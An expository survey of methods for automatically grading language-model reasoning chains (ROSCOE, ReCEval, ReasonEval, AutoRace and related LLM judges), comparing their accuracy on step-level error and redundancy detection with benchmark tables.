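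On human-labelled GSM8K chains, the same fine-tuned Informativeness-Chain score had correlations of about 0.1 with overall quality, logic errors and arithmetic errors, none statistically significant. The comparison isn't exact, because the problems were different and only seven chains had arithmetic errors. Still, fine-tuning seems to have trained the model to detect the planted alterations more than mistakes in general.

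A high correlation also isn't enough to set a cutoff between pass and fail. Within one dataset, altered and unaltered chains often had clearly different scores, but the whole range shifted between datasets. On EntailmentBank, a set of science questions, an Informativeness-Chain cutoff of about 0.95 separated chains with a repeated step from good ones. On EQASC, another set of questions with explanations, the same cutoff would have rejected almost every chain, including the good ones. Golovneva and colleagues found no fixed threshold that worked across datasets. Anyone who wants pass/fail verdicts from ROSCOE therefore has to calibrate it on labelled chains from the same task, which requires some of the human labour that reference-free grading was meant to avoid.

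### Why a wrong step can look right

Similarity is a poor test of whether a reasoning step is correct because a small change in wording, especially to a number, can make a true statement false. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 widely used embedding models on invented financial text and found that they generally struggle to capture numerical details. In the paper's example, one sentence says a company's market share grew by 2% and another says it grew by 20%. The sentences differ by one character but mean very different things to an investor.

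A chain that ROSCOE scored highly shows the same weakness. In the problem, Rory orders two sandwiches at $7.50, two bags of chips at $1.50 and two cookies at $1.00, with a 20% delivery fee and a $5 tip. The model charged her for only one of each and got $17 instead of $29. It quoted the prices, fee and tip correctly, so its sentences closely match the source. Its token-level faithfulness of 0.801 was among the highest in the set.

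False inferences are also hard to detect with cosine similarity because it is the same in both directions, whereas "Rex is a dog" implies "Rex is an animal" but not the reverse. A good inference should add something the source doesn't state, which can make it less similar to the source than a copied sentence. One altered EntailmentBank chain explains that hunting reduces animal populations and that a species whose population falls to zero is extinct, then concludes that if hunting reduces a population to zero, the animal "will not be extinct". Its Informativeness-Chain score was 0.983. Golovneva and colleagues note that the score was very sensitive to negation elsewhere but missed this negation, which was in a conclusion whose wording did not overlap with the source.

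Xia and colleagues later tested ROSCOE on MR-MATH, a set of solutions that all reach the right answer, some through a wrong step. For detecting solutions with an invalid step, the semantic-alignment scores had an AUC of 57.5 out of 100, and the semantic-similarity scores had 49.6. With only 159 solutions, even 57.5 is not clearly better than chance. For detecting redundant steps in a separate set of 300 solutions, the AUCs were 53.9 and 52.7, so ROSCOE's success with redundancy in GPT-3's chains did not carry over. On larger sets of grade-school problems, its AUC for detecting wrong solutions ranged from 52.1 to 60.1.

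These results show that comparing embeddings is of little use for finding false-positive chains. They don't cover the contradiction scores, which Xia and colleagues left out.

### ReCEval: does the step help to predict the answer?

A few months after ROSCOE, *ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) replaced similarity with two other measurements. It treats a chain as an informal proof, in which each step should be correct and bring the answer closer.

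To measure correctness, ReCEval splits a step into separate claims and sorts them into premises and a conclusion. An NLI model then estimates the probability that the premises imply the conclusion. This test is stricter than ROSCOE's because it penalizes unsupported claims even when they contradict nothing, whereas ROSCOE's lowers the score only for contradictions. ReCEval also checks separately whether the conclusion contradicts the source or earlier conclusions.

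For informativeness, a language model predicts the chain's final answer with and without the step:

information gain = log P(answer, given the chain up to and including the step) − log P(answer, given only the earlier steps)

Suppose the model gives "25" a probability of 0.2 before a step in Henry's solution and 0.8 after it. With logarithms to base 2, the gain is log 0.8 − log 0.2 = 2 bits. If the next step says that 25 miles is less than half of the trip, the probability stays at 0.8 and the gain is zero. ReCEval can therefore flag a useless step even if it doesn't repeat an earlier one, which ROSCOE can't do directly without a reference. A chain's score on each measure is the score of its worst step.

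This formula uses the chain's own answer, so the method needs no answer key. But a step that strongly supports a wrong answer then counts as informative, and only the correctness measure could catch it.

Prasad and colleagues compared the best variants of ROSCOE and ReCEval on a harder set of planted errors in EntailmentBank. ReCEval raised the correlation from 0.62 to 0.89 for invented information, from 0.54 to 0.67 for irrelevant sentences and from 0.22 to 0.39 for swapped steps. ROSCOE remained better at finding word-for-word repetition (0.83 against 0.66). On human-labelled GSM8K chains, ReCEval's gains were smaller, from 0.28 to 0.36 for overall quality and from 0.22 to 0.25 for logic errors. A correlation of 0.36 means that the score ranks a better chain above a worse one about two times in three.

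ReCEval also works best when everything a step relies on appears in the source or in earlier steps, and less well when an inference needs a lot of unstated knowledge. Prasad and colleagues did not design it to find arithmetic errors, and they suggest using a calculator for those.

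## How does ReasonEval turn grading into classification?

Unlike ROSCOE and ReCEval, ReasonEval was trained on people's judgments of individual reasoning steps. Xia and colleagues released it in April 2024 and published the paper at the AAAI conference in 2025. ReasonEval sorts each step into one of three classes, and two short formulas turn the class probabilities into scores for validity and redundancy.

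### Three outputs instead of a vocabulary

A language model normally ends in a layer that computes a probability for every token that could come next. Xia and colleagues replaced this layer with one that has three outputs. "Positive" means that a step is correct and contributes to the solution, "neutral" that it is correct but makes no progress, and "negative" that it is wrong. At the last token of each step, the model computes a probability for each label, and the three add up to 1. The base models process text from left to right, so these probabilities depend only on the question and the chain up to that point.

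Xia and colleagues trained seven versions from different base models. Six have 7 billion parameters, and the seventh, based on the mathematics model Llemma, has 34 billion.

The training labels come from PRM800K, a dataset that OpenAI released in 2023. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written for problems from the MATH set (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step*). The labellers saw the correct final answers but no worked solutions.

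The labeling instructions don't quite match the way ReasonEval uses the labels. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress, and every other step was negative. A correct step that put a long calculation in one line could therefore be labeled negative. The neutral label also covers more than redundancy, since Lightman and colleagues say it indicates ambiguity and could apply to a subtly misleading step.

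Lightman and colleagues mostly picked solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their best grader at the time, because labels on convincing mistakes are more informative. Only 14.2% of the solutions end correctly. Labellers almost always stopped at the first wrong step, so 73.1% of the labelled steps are still correct, and the dataset contains very little reasoning after a mistake.

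Lightman and colleagues used the labels to train a process reward model that picked the best of many candidate solutions, whereas Xia and colleagues use ReasonEval's scores to describe the quality of the reasoning.

### From probabilities to a verdict

The scores for a step are:

validity = p(positive) + p(neutral)

redundancy = p(neutral)

A chain's validity is the lowest validity of any step, and its redundancy is the highest redundancy of any step. The table applies these formulas to Llama's faulty chain about Henry's bike trip, using invented probabilities.

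| Step | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Validity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 20 + 15 = 35 miles between the stops | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 2. 60 − 35 = 25 miles without stopping | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 3. The answer is 25 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Whole chain | | | | 0.35 (lowest) | 0.20 (highest) |

In their main tests, Xia and colleagues call a step or chain invalid if its validity is below 0.5, and redundant if its redundancy is above 0.15. Step 1 therefore makes the chain invalid, even though the answer is right. Step 3 also makes the chain redundant. "Positive" is by far the most probable class for that step, but the cutoff is low enough that a modest probability of redundancy exceeds it.

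### Why the lowest score?

Averaging the three validity scores would give 0.65, and the faulty chain would pass. One wrong step can ruin an argument however good the others are, but the longer the chain, the less that step lowers the average. For chains in which the model doesn't go back and correct itself, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) states that a chain is correct if and only if every step is correct.

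Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores instead, to estimate the probability that every step is correct. For Henry's chain, the product is 0.22. But a product falls with every added step. A chain of 14 sound steps, each with a validity of 0.95, has a product of 0.49 and would fail at a cutoff of 0.5, though its minimum is still 0.95.

*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) measured how much this matters when a reward model chooses among 32 chains by replacing one candidate with a copy of another chain that had one step removed. Averaged across seven reward models and two sets of problems, the replacement changed the model's choice about 10 percentage points more often with the product than with the minimum. A changed choice isn't necessarily a worse one, though. Lightman and colleagues' model solved 78.2% of test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, so the rule made little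 difference to finding right answers.

The evidence for the minimum in ReasonEval itself is weaker than Xia and colleagues suggest. They report that it beats both the arithmetic and the geometric mean by a large margin on MR-MATH, but the figures they give for the minimum are identical to their results for single steps and so don't belong in a comparison of whole chains. The correct whole-chain figures, in their main results, put the minimum ahead of the geometric mean for six of the seven versions, by 0.5 to 6 points of AUC (out of 100), and slightly behind for the seventh. For the 34-billion-parameter version, the minimum scores 90.8 and the geometric mean 90.3. The logical argument for the minimum is still good, but the measured advantage is small for the best models.

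For redundancy, averaging the step scores worked slightly better than taking the maximum. For the largest version, the AUC was 64.2 with averaging and 62.7 with the maximum. Xia and colleagues suggest that the redundancy scores are less accurate and that averaging reduces the noise. Taking the maximum increases the noise because it picks out the step with the largest error. If each useful step had an independent 5% chance of wrongly exceeding the cutoff, a chain of ten useful steps would have a 40% chance of being wrongly flagged as redundant. Xia and colleagues kept the maximum anyway, partly because they expected better models to make the step scores more accurate.

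### How well does it find bad steps?

To build MR-MATH, Xia and colleagues had undergraduates with a solid background in mathematics label solutions from two families of models, Abel and WizardMath. They found a wrong step in 83 solutions and none in 76. All the solutions reach the right answer, so a grader can't succeed by checking the answer alone. The solutions also differ in style from the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K.

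The redundancy test uses 300 solutions from PRM800K's test set, half of which contain redundant steps. This gives ReasonEval an advantage, since it was trained on solutions in the same style, labeled under the same rules.

The table gives macro-F1 out of 100. The "chain" columns are for deciding whether a solution contains the fault, and the "step" columns are for locating it. The GPT-4 figures are for the version available at the time, prompted as an LLM judge.

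| Grader | Wrong step: chain | Wrong step: step | Redundancy: chain | Redundancy: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 57.1 | 54.2 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral-7B) | 70.1 | 60.0 | 50.4 | 42.7 |
| ReasonEval (Mistral-7B) | 78.0 | 68.6 | 60.7 | 59.7 |
| ReasonEval (WizardMath-7B-V1.1) | 78.6 | 73.9 | 61.6 | 59.7 |
| ReasonEval (Llemma-34B) | 79.6 | 77.5 | 58.3 | 57.5 |

The 34-billion-parameter version beat GPT-4 by 6.4 points at recognising faulty chains. On a set this small, that is about ten verdicts, so some of the difference could be due to chance. The model beat GPT-4 by 16.5 points at locating the wrong step. Its AUC for faulty chains was 90.8, compared with 57.5 for the better of the two ROSCOE scores.

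The redundancy results are poor for every grader. The difference between 58.3 and 57.1 is negligible, and random guessing would score about 50. Base models that were better at mathematics generally produced better validity scores, but not better redundancy scores.

### Human labels and automatic ones

Math-Shepherd, also in the table, is a process reward model trained without human labels. To train it, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had a language model continue each solution eight times from every step, and they labelled a step as good if at least one continuation reached the right answer. This gave them about 440,000 labelled solutions, nearly six times as many as in PRM800K.

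The human labels were still more useful for finding mistakes. With the same base model, Mistral-7B, training on PRM800K gave an AUC of 85.1 for detecting faulty chains in MR-MATH, compared with 77.3 for Math-Shepherd. This is probably because the continuation method can reward a wrong step, such as Llama's claim about the 35 miles. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) also describes wrong steps being rewarded when a continuation later corrects them.

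The labels also depend on the model that writes the continuations. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, had two models label the steps of 1,000 solutions this way, and the labels matched for only 79% of the steps.

Math-Shepherd has only two classes, so it can't separate useful steps from harmless but useless ones, which helps explain its low redundancy scores. Wang, Li and colleagues found little difference between two classes and three for choosing and reinforcing good solutions, which was their purpose. A third class is more useful for finding out what is wrong with a chain.

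### Does it work on other problems?

Xia and colleagues trained ReasonEval on MATH problems, and MR-MATH uses the same kind of problem, so they also tested it on MR-GSM8K, which has human-labelled solutions to grade-school problems. About 1,400 of these problems are in their original form, and about 1,400 are reversed, so that the question gives the original answer and asks for one of the original numbers. A reversed version of Henry's problem would give the 25 miles he rode between the stops and ask how far the second stop was from the end.

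| Grader | Original: chain | Original: step | Reversed: chain | Reversed: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.7 | 69.0 | 72.2 | 52.2 |
| ReasonEval (Llemma-34B) | 81.0 | 73.5 | 76.1 | 69.3 |
| ReasonEval (WizardMath-7B-V1.1) | 74.1 | 72.8 | 74.4 | 70.5 |
| ReasonEval (Mistral-7B) | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.0 | 61.5 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral-7B) | 86.0 | 73.4 | 77.2 | 59.6 |

On the original problems, GPT-4 matched the largest ReasonEval model at recognising faulty chains and did much better than the two smaller ones. ReasonEval was better than GPT-4 at locating errors, especially in reversed problems, although the Mistral version scored below GPT-4 on three of the four measures. Math-Shepherd had the best chain-level scores, but its training data included GSM8K problems, so its scores don't test transfer.

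The cutoff caused some of the losses. On the original problems, the WizardMath version had a higher AUC than the Llemma version (90.7 against 88.1) but a much lower F1. It ranked the chains better, but 0.5 was a poor cutoff for separating them. ReasonEval therefore needs calibration on new material, as ROSCOE does, though to a lesser degree.

Results on a later test, PRMBench, were less favourable. Song and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter ReasonEval passed 95.5% of correct steps but caught only 21.2% of faulty ones, so a pass from it is weak evidence that a step is sound. The 34-billion-parameter version passed 79.1% of correct steps and caught 48.4% of faulty ones, while GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, passed 82.9% and caught 58.2%. These figures cover all kinds of planted error, including redundancy.

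*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) traces such leniency partly to the surplus of correct steps in PRM800K. A model trained on mostly correct steps tends to mark new steps correct if they look plausible. The surplus can't be the whole explanation, because both versions of ReasonEval learned from the same labels and the larger one was much less lenient.

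### What Xia and colleagues did with the scores

ReasonEval's main use in the paper was to estimate how often mathematical language models reach right answers through wrong steps. Ten models each generated 100 solutions to every MATH problem, and the 34-billion-parameter version of ReasonEval scored them. The validity cutoff was lowered to 0.25 for this purpose, and the false-positive rate is the share of right-answer solutions that score below it.

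The false-positive rate was about 40% for the weakest model, fell as accuracy rose, and then levelled off near 20%. WizardMath-7B-V1.1 solved 31.0% of the problems and WizardMath-70B only 18.7%, yet their false-positive rates were nearly the same, at 16.7% and 16.5%. Xia and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy doesn't ensure better reasoning.

The levelling off may have a simpler explanation. A stronger model solves harder problems, and ProcessBench found that correct answers to harder problems more often come with errors in the reasoning. So the model's reasoning could improve on every problem while its overall false-positive rate stayed the same.

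Xia and colleagues also had people check one solution per problem from two of the models. For Abel-13B, the human rate was 29.2% and ReasonEval's was 29.8%. For WizardMath-13B, the rates were 28.3% and 31.3%. They used these checks to help choose the cutoff of 0.25, so the close agreement is not an independent test of that cutoff. Similar rates also don't show that people and ReasonEval rejected the same solutions, since missed errors and false alarms can cancel out.

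In a second experiment, they used the WizardMath-7B-V1.1 version to filter training data. They started with 10,000 solutions by GPT-3.5-turbo and removed those with a validity below 0.5 or a redundancy above 0.15, which left 56.7% of the set. They then trained Mistral-7B on different selections and tested it on MATH:

| Training data | Share of the full set | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 100% | 22.2% |
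| Filtered for validity and redundancy | 56.7% | 22.0% |
| Random selection of the same size (average of three) | 56.7% | 20.0% |

The filter thus discarded nearly half the data with almost no loss of accuracy. Xia and colleagues also report better validity and redundancy scores for the trained model's solutions. That result is less persuasive because ReasonEval both filtered the data and scored the solutions. The accuracy figures avoid this problem because they depend only on the final answers.

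### Chains that backtrack

Researchers were still using ReasonEval in October 2026, when *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced IGPO, a method that trains reasoning models to leave out unnecessary steps. To check that the shortened chains were still sound, the researchers scored them with the 7-billion-parameter ReasonEval. IGPO's chains had higher validity than those from a rival method, AttnPO, on most of six mathematical test sets, and lower redundancy on all six.

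The clearest gains in validity were on the competition sets AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, where IGPO's responses averaged 4,356 and 5,275 tokens. Xia and colleagues trained ReasonEval on sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, so the average response was more than twice as long as any sequence in its training. Length can also bias the comparison in favour of the method with shorter chains, because every extra step is another chance for a low minimum or a high maximum. This probably matters little on AIME 2025, where AttnPO's responses were only slightly longer than IGPO's, but on the grade-school set GSM8K they were about 70% longer.

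Unlike the version of GPT-4 behind PRM800K, modern reasoning models also try an approach, find a mistake and start again. For example, a model might write that Henry's stops are 35 miles apart, then add, "No, that is the distance outside the stops, so the gap is 60 − 35 = 25." The correction is sound, but ReasonEval gives the whole chain its lowest step score, which here belongs to the withdrawn step. That score correctly indicates that the chain contains a wrong step, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the final argument holds.

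Yang and colleagues tested three other process reward models on this kind of reasoning. They used two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. In the first set every step was correct, and in the second each solution included a mistake and then its correction. They counted both kinds as correct. Math-Shepherd's accuracy fell from 79% on the first set to 27% on the second, Skywork-PRM-7B's from 93% to 59%, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's from 98% to 88%.

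In another test, a reward model trained on PRM800K passed 96.3% of the correct steps in long solutions, but only 64.0% of the steps it passed were correct. ReasonEval was not in this test, but it was trained on the same labels and was similarly lenient on PRMBench, so it would probably miss many errors here too.

The three-class design could be kept with new labels. Yang and colleagues had an LLM label long solutions under two added rules. A step that builds on an earlier mistake is wrong, and a step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach is correct. A model trained on these labels passed fewer of the correct steps (80.6%), but 85.0% of the steps it passed were correct. The labelling instructions for *VersaPRM* (2025) also allow a good step to correct an earlier mistake, and they keep a middle class for correct but redundant steps. Better step labels don't solve the problem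 with the minimum, because a verdict on the final argument would also have to ignore the steps that the model has withdrawn.

Redundancy is even harder to judge in a long chain. Much of the text may re-examine an answer the model has already found, and *First Try Matters* (2025) disputes the common belief that models correct themselves mainly through such reflection. Still, nobody can tell from the first line of a check whether it will find a mistake. Similarly, the step "The first stop is at mile 20" is useful if a later step needs the number and redundant otherwise, but ReasonEval has to score it before reading what follows. *CoTJudger* (2026) instead works on the finished chain. It maps which steps depend on which, then looks for the shortest path to the correct answer.

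## How does AutoRace write its own marking criteria?

Unlike ROSCOE and ReasonEval, AutoRace (Automatic Reasoning Chain Evaluation) prompts a general LLM, GPT-4, to grade reasoning chains. The grade therefore depends on how well GPT-4 reasons and on the criteria in its prompt. Hao and colleagues, who released AutoRace in April 2024, wanted a prompt suited to each kind of task without writing each one by hand. They have GPT-4 examine a few incorrect chains and turn the mistakes into marking criteria.

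### From four mistakes to a list

The method works as follows:

1. A language model, called the student, answers questions from a task's training set, which comes with final answers and worked solutions.
2. AutoRace compares each answer with the key and keeps the chains that got it wrong, until it has enough (usually four).
3. GPT-4 reads each wrong chain next to the question and the reference solution, and names the mistake.
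4. GPT-4 condenses the mistakes into a short list of general criteria.
5. To grade a new chain, GPT-4 gets only the question, the chain and the criteria. It checks each step and outputs CORRECT or INCORRECT.

In practice, one prompt covers both the third and fourth steps. GPT-4 gets all four wrong chains together, summarises the mistakes, and writes criteria general enough for grading other answers. For GSM8K, the four mistakes were these:

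| Question, shortened | The student's mistake | Criterion it probably led to |
|---|---|---|
| Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She uses 7 and sells the rest at $2 each. What does she earn? | Works out (16 − 7) × $2 as $6 | Accurate calculation |
| Claire eats 3 eggs a day. How many dozen is that in four weeks? | Stops at 84 eggs and never converts them to 7 dozen | Correct units, and an answer to the question asked |
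| Two pairs of heels cost $99, which is $5 less than a pair of boots. What do the boots cost? | Subtracts the $5 instead of adding it | Understanding the question |
| Mark buys a $400 radiator at 80% off and pays $150 for labour. What does he pay in all? | Charges him the $320 discount, not the $80 price | Understanding the question, or applying the right concept |

The finished list has six criteria: accurate calculations, consistency with the details of the question, suitable mathematical concepts, correct units, a final answer that addresses the question, and a logical, step-by-step explanation. The last criterion doesn't correspond to any of the four mistakes, so GPT-4 probably added it from its general knowledge of marking.

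AutoRace marks a whole chain INCORRECT if a single step fails. ReasonEval applies the same principle when it takes the lowest step score, but AutoRace gives one verdict per chain and no step scores. GPT-4 also explains the verdict in words. For example, AutoRace rejected Llama's chain about Henry's bike trip.

AutoRace grades without reference solutions, but GPT-4 needs them to find the mistakes when building the list of criteria. It needs only four per task, far less data than the 800,000 labelled steps ReasonEval relies on. If a task has no worked solutions, someone would still have to write a few.

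The method also assumes that a chain with a wrong answer must contain a mistake, which is usually but not always true. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 300 chains for multi-step arithmetic problems, of which 255 had wrong answers. Their annotators found a mistake in only 238 of the 300, so at least 17 chains had a wrong answer but no marked mistake. The annotators may have missed some errors, and some correct answers may have been counted as wrong because their format didn't match the key exactly.

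It's also uncertain how well GPT-4 finds mistakes, even with a reference solution. Hao and colleagues expect it to have a good chance, including on problems it couldn't solve alone. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave a later model, GPT-4o, wrong solutions and asked for the first wrong step. With a reference solution, it found the step in 63.6% of grade-school solutions and 43.7% of harder ones from PRM800K, compared with 54.5% and 39.3% without one. The reference helped less than one might expect, partly because students often solve a problem differently, so their steps don't match those in the reference.

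In AutoRace, GPT-4 only has to describe what went wrong in a reasoning chain, which is easier than naming the exact step. A criterion such as "check the calculations" can be sound even if GPT-4 misdiagnosed the chain that prompted it.

### Earlier prompts for LLM judges

Before AutoRace, researchers wrote the judge's instructions by hand. Hangfeng He and colleagues based the prompt for SocREval on the Socratic method of teaching through questions. It tells GPT-4 to solve the problem itself, analyse the chain against its own solution, and then give a score from 1 to 5, considering both the explanation and the answer. Each prompt includes one worked example of grading.

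On four of the human-labelled datasets from the ROSCOE paper, SocREval's scores had an average correlation (Somers' D) of 0.58 with human ratings of overall quality, compared with 0.40 for a plain request for a score. On GSM8K, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.82, about the same as the 0.81 ROSCOE achieved with a human reference solution. Asking GPT-4 to solve the problem first was enough to reach 0.74, presumably because its solution can stand in for the missing reference. Solving the problem first helped much less on ESNLI, which covers whether one text supports another. The improvement there came from the written analysis.

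The obvious risk is that GPT-4's own solution may be wrong and mislead it.

Tyen and colleagues tested three simpler prompts, each with three worked examples:

- **Direct (trace)** shows the judge the whole chain and asks for the number of the first wrong step, or "No" if there isn't one.
- **Direct (step)** asks for a yes or no on each step in turn, showing only the chain up to that step.
- **CoT (step)** does the same, but the judge reasons in writing before each verdict. CoT stands for chain of thought.

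Checking each step separately gives the judge more chances to find a mistake, but false alarms also add up over a long chain, as they do with ReasonEval's redundancy scores. Tyen and colleagues suggest this is why judges became less accurate on mistake-free chains as the prompts became more elaborate.

### How accurate are the verdicts?

Hao and colleagues compared all these prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, on six sets of chains that people had labelled correct or incorrect. Two sets came from the ROSCOE paper, three came from Tyen and colleagues, and Hao and colleagues labelled the sixth, StrategyQA, themselves. They also tested a plain answer check.

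The last column below shows the accuracy a grader would get by marking every chain wrong. It is calculated from the published label counts and is not in their paper.

| Dataset | Wrong / correct chains | AutoRace | SocREval | Answer check | Always INCORRECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 99 / 101 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Arithmetic | 238 / 62 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| StrategyQA | 129 / 71 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
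| COSMOS-QA | 148 / 31 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Logical deduction | 294 / 6 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Word sorting | 266 / 34 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Average | | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

AutoRace has the highest average, but the imaginary grader that rejects every chain beats it on three of the six datasets. This is largely because Tyen and colleagues wanted plenty of mistakes to study and chose sets in which 85% of the chains had wrong answers. They also reported how well a grader would do by rejecting everything, which Hao and colleagues left out of their comparison.

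Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure here. The next table shows it, calculated from the success rates that Hao and colleagues publish for wrong and correct chains, averaged over the six datasets.

| Grader | Wrong chains caught | Correct chains passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| AutoRace | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| SocREval | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| CoT (step) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
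| Direct (trace) | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Direct (step) | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Always INCORRECT | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

AutoRace is still the best of the prompted judges, and its lead over SocREval grows from 4 points to 7. The two catch the same share of wrong chains, so the lead comes entirely from AutoRace rejecting fewer correct ones. On StrategyQA, AutoRace passed 72% of the correct chains and SocREval passed 24%. However, SocREval normally gives a score from 1 to 5, so its pass rate depends on the cutoff, and a more lenient cutoff might have narrowed the gap.

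These averages are a little rough because the logic set has only six correct chains, though AutoRace still leads SocREval by 0.80 to 0.73 without that set. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. AutoRace's success rates on the arithmetic set (0.90 on wrong chains and 0.85 on correct ones) imply an overall accuracy of about 0.89, but the published overall accuracy is 0.85.

AutoRace no longer beats the answer check, but comes within three points of it without access to the answers. That is probably the more impressive result, because such a grader could work on questions that have no answer key.

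AutoRace is weakest on common-sense reasoning. On COSMOS-QA, it passed only 45% of the chains that people had labelled correct, about 14 out of 31. The other judges had trouble there too, and Direct (step) passed just 3%. Common-sense arguments leave a lot unsaid, so a judge that checks every step strictly can find a gap in almost any of them.

On average, AutoRace also caught 70.4% of the false-positive chains, all of which an answer check would pass. This average covers at most five datasets, because the arithmetic set contains no such chains. It weights the datasets equally, although the number of false-positive chains in each varies from about 15 to 55.

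Someone with an answer key could discard the chains with wrong answers and then run AutoRace on the rest. Of the 100 StrategyQA chains with right answers, 39 are flawed. If AutoRace catches 70% of those and wrongly rejects 28% of the 61 sound ones, it flags about 27 flawed chains and 17 sound ones. Roughly two in five of its warnings would be false, so it would be more useful for choosing which chains a person should read than for rejecting them automatically.

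### How much does the list contribute?

AutoRace does better than the older prompts, but it's hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the criteria. The Direct (trace) prompt lets GPT-4 write only one token. With AutoRace, GPT-4 writes about 400 tokens, so it can work through the problem before it decides. Hao and colleagues don't report a control that gives GPT-4 the same prompt without the criteria and the same room to reason.

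AutoRace's average accuracy was 0.85 when GPT-4 wrote the criteria from two wrong reasoning chains, and 0.86 when it used four or ten. The paper gives two reasons for this stability. GPT-4 can add sensible criteria that none of the examples illustrate, such as accurate calculation in mathematics, and its existing knowledge of grading may help it catch kinds of error that the list omits. Both reasons are plausible, but they also suggest that the mistakes in the example chains may not matter very much.

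Using the GSM8K list for every task lowered the average only from 0.86 to 0.84. The losses were mainly on common-sense questions, where the score fell from 0.79 to 0.73 on StrategyQA and from 0.78 to 0.69 on COSMOS-QA. This is the clearest sign that the wording of the list matters, because the rest of the prompt stayed the same. However, it shows only that suitable criteria are better than criteria about calculations and units. GPT-4 might have done just as well on common-sense questions with no list.

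In a later study, *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models write good criteria. LLM judges chose the better of two responses, and the worse one often looked more polished. The judges were 2 to 19 percentage points more accurate with their own criteria than with none, and another 22 to 28 points more accurate with criteria written by people. The first comparison has the same problem as Hao and colleagues', since the judges without criteria also had to answer without any written reasoning, but the second avoids it because only the source of the criteria changed.

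In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" but gives no interest rate. The human criteria reward a response that asks for the rate, but the model's criteria miss this and check the arithmetic, so they favour a response that makes up a rate of 3% and calculates with it correctly. However, the judges in this test wrote their criteria from the user's request alone, whereas AutoRace learns from real mistakes and reference solutions.

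Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, tested a method much closer to AutoRace on a larger scale. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet collect roughly 250 specific errors for each field from wrong chains, usually with access to the correct solutions. The same model then used each field's list to predict whether new chains had reached the right answer. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.68 in coding, from 0.54 to 0.59 in mathematics and from 0.68 to 0.71 in chemical engineering, but didn't improve for philosophy and psychology questions.

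Much of the change came from the judge rejecting chains more readily. In mathematics, it caught 61% of the chains with wrong answers, up from 16%, but the published figures imply that it passed only about 56% of the chains with right answers, down from 92%.

The judge with the list also read a summary of each chain, while the judge without the list read the full text. When Weir and colleagues left out the summary, the judge with the list did worse than the plain prompt in all three technical fields. The researchers had to cut some of those chains short because of their length, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, the summary may have contributed as much to the improvement as the list.

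Weir and colleagues also ran the judge on the same chains they had used to build the list. Every wrong chain should have matched an error on the list, but the judge detected only 44% of them in coding, 43% in mathematics and 66% in chemical engineering. The judge could identify an error when it had the correct solution, but could then miss the same error when it had only a description. This is a problem for AutoRace too, because GPT-4 has the solution when it writes the criteria but not when it applies them.

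### Ranking methods and models

Hao and colleagues also used AutoRace to compare methods and models, starting with several ways of prompting Llama-2-70B. In ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes one chain from start to finish. On GSM8K, 54% of its answers were right, but AutoRace passed only 37% of its chains. Reasoning via Planning (RAP) instead has the model explore several possible steps and keep the promising ones. With RAP, 64% of the answers were right and 58% of the chains passed, a much smaller gap.

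On StrategyQA, RAP had the opposite effect. It got 77% of the answers right, about the same as ordinary prompting, but AutoRace passed only 28% of its chains, compared with 34% for ordinary prompting. The researchers used GPT-4's explanations to find out why. RAP has the model generate and answer a series of sub-questions, which tends to add details. One chain, on whether Kublai Khan or his grandfather practised monogamy, included the claim that Kublai Khan had a harem of 7,000 women. AutoRace marked the number as an error, although the answer doesn't depend on it. Failing a chain for any wrong step penalises models that add more detail, even if their main argument is sound.

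They then compared nine models. The table shows six of them on four tasks. AutoRace graded the reasoning chains for GSM8K and StrategyQA. Programs checked those for PrOntoQA, which consists of logical deductions, and Blocksworld, in which the model plans how to stack blocks.

| Model | GSM8K: right answers | GSM8K: AutoRace | StrategyQA: right answers | StrategyQA: AutoRace | PrOntoQA | Blocksworld |
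|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 turbo | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
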